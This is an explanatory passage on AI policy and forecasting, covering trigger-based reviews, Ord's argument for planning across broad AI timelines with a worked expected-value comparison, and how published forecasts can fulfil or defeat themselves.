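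That caution can lead to delay, because officials who promise only to reconsider can keep doing so until it is too late to act. A compromise is to make the review automatic but leave the response open, so that when a trigger is met, a named official must publish a decision within, say, 30 days.

Waiting for triggers can also be too slow even if everyone responds at once. Suppose a warning sign normally comes three years before a dangerous capability, and a country needs two years to prepare. If AI research triples in speed, the warning comes only one year ahead, and the country is ready a year too late. The remedy is to do the slow preparation before the trigger. Sarma and colleagues point out that better unemployment insurance takes years of legislation and administrative work, so a government that wants to expand it when jobs disappear has to build the system beforehand and use the trigger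 only to switch it on.

For the same reason, they think yearly assessments would be too infrequent if transformative capabilities could appear in the late 2020s. They also want forecasts to be conditional on decisions. An official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little from this about whether a particular policy would lower the chance to 10%. Such questions are among the hardest for both people and AI forecasting systems to answer.

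### Planning over broad timelines

*Broad Timelines*, Ord's essay for Forethought, recommends planning for the whole distribution of dates rather than the most likely one. Ord divides Kokotajlo's timeline from early 2026 by American presidential terms. It gave a 28% chance that AI would surpass top experts during the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. Someone who planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would probably be wrong about the date.

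Uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive doesn't justify picking whichever date is convenient. Ord compares someone who does this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as normal because the experts also consider "no eruption" credible.

The world would be least prepared for transformative AI if it arrived early, so Ord thinks governments and academics should put more effort into that case than its probability alone would suggest. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be overdoing this. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, the leading companies, the technology and the balance of power may all be different. Plans that depend on today's politicians or on one company's goodwill would then be of little use. Founding a research field or training students takes longer to produce results but could achieve far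 more. When someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, Ord guesses that it remains the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that transformative AI arrives first.

The choice between a long and a short project depends on the chance that transformative AI arrives early and on how much more valuable immediate work is. Suppose, roughly, that a five-year project is worth 5 units if it finishes in time and nothing otherwise, while a one-year project is worth 3. With Ord's 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, the long project has an expected value of 4 and is the better choice. But Ord also notes that few people work on AI safety now compared with how many may do so later, which makes immediate work more valuable. If that raises the short project's value by half, to 4.5, the short project is better. Even without that increase, the short project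 is better if the chance of transformative AI within five years is above 40%.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters would probably be above that line after their revisions of November 2026. This change weakens Ord's numbers more than his general advice. A person has to choose one project, but a large foundation can fund some work for 2028 and some for 2040.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

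People respond to forecasts, so publishing one can make it more or less accurate. Moore's law began as an observation about how quickly the number of components on a chip was growing. The semiconductor industry then used it as a target when planning research and investment, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Sarma and colleagues expect the same of AI forecasts. A prediction that AGI is near can attract money and talent that bring it closer, but it can also provoke regulation that slows it down. A prediction that AGI is far off can keep money and talent away, which delays it. Forecasters and AI companies share social circles, which makes it easier for a popular date to reinforce itself.

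A warning may prompt a response that makes the forecast wrong. Suppose a disaster has a 30% chance if governments do nothing and a 5% chance if they respond, and the probability that they respond is twice the published forecast. If a forecaster publishes 30%, there is a 60% chance of a response, and the true risk falls to 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%. If she publishes 15%, the chance of a response is only 30%, and the risk is 22.5%. The only forecast that remains correct after publication is 20%, which produces a 40% chance of a response and a risk of 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%.

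In practice nobody knows how governments will react, so she can't calculate that figure. She can avoid the circularity by publishing the 30% and the 5% separately, which also lets governments see how much a response would achieve.
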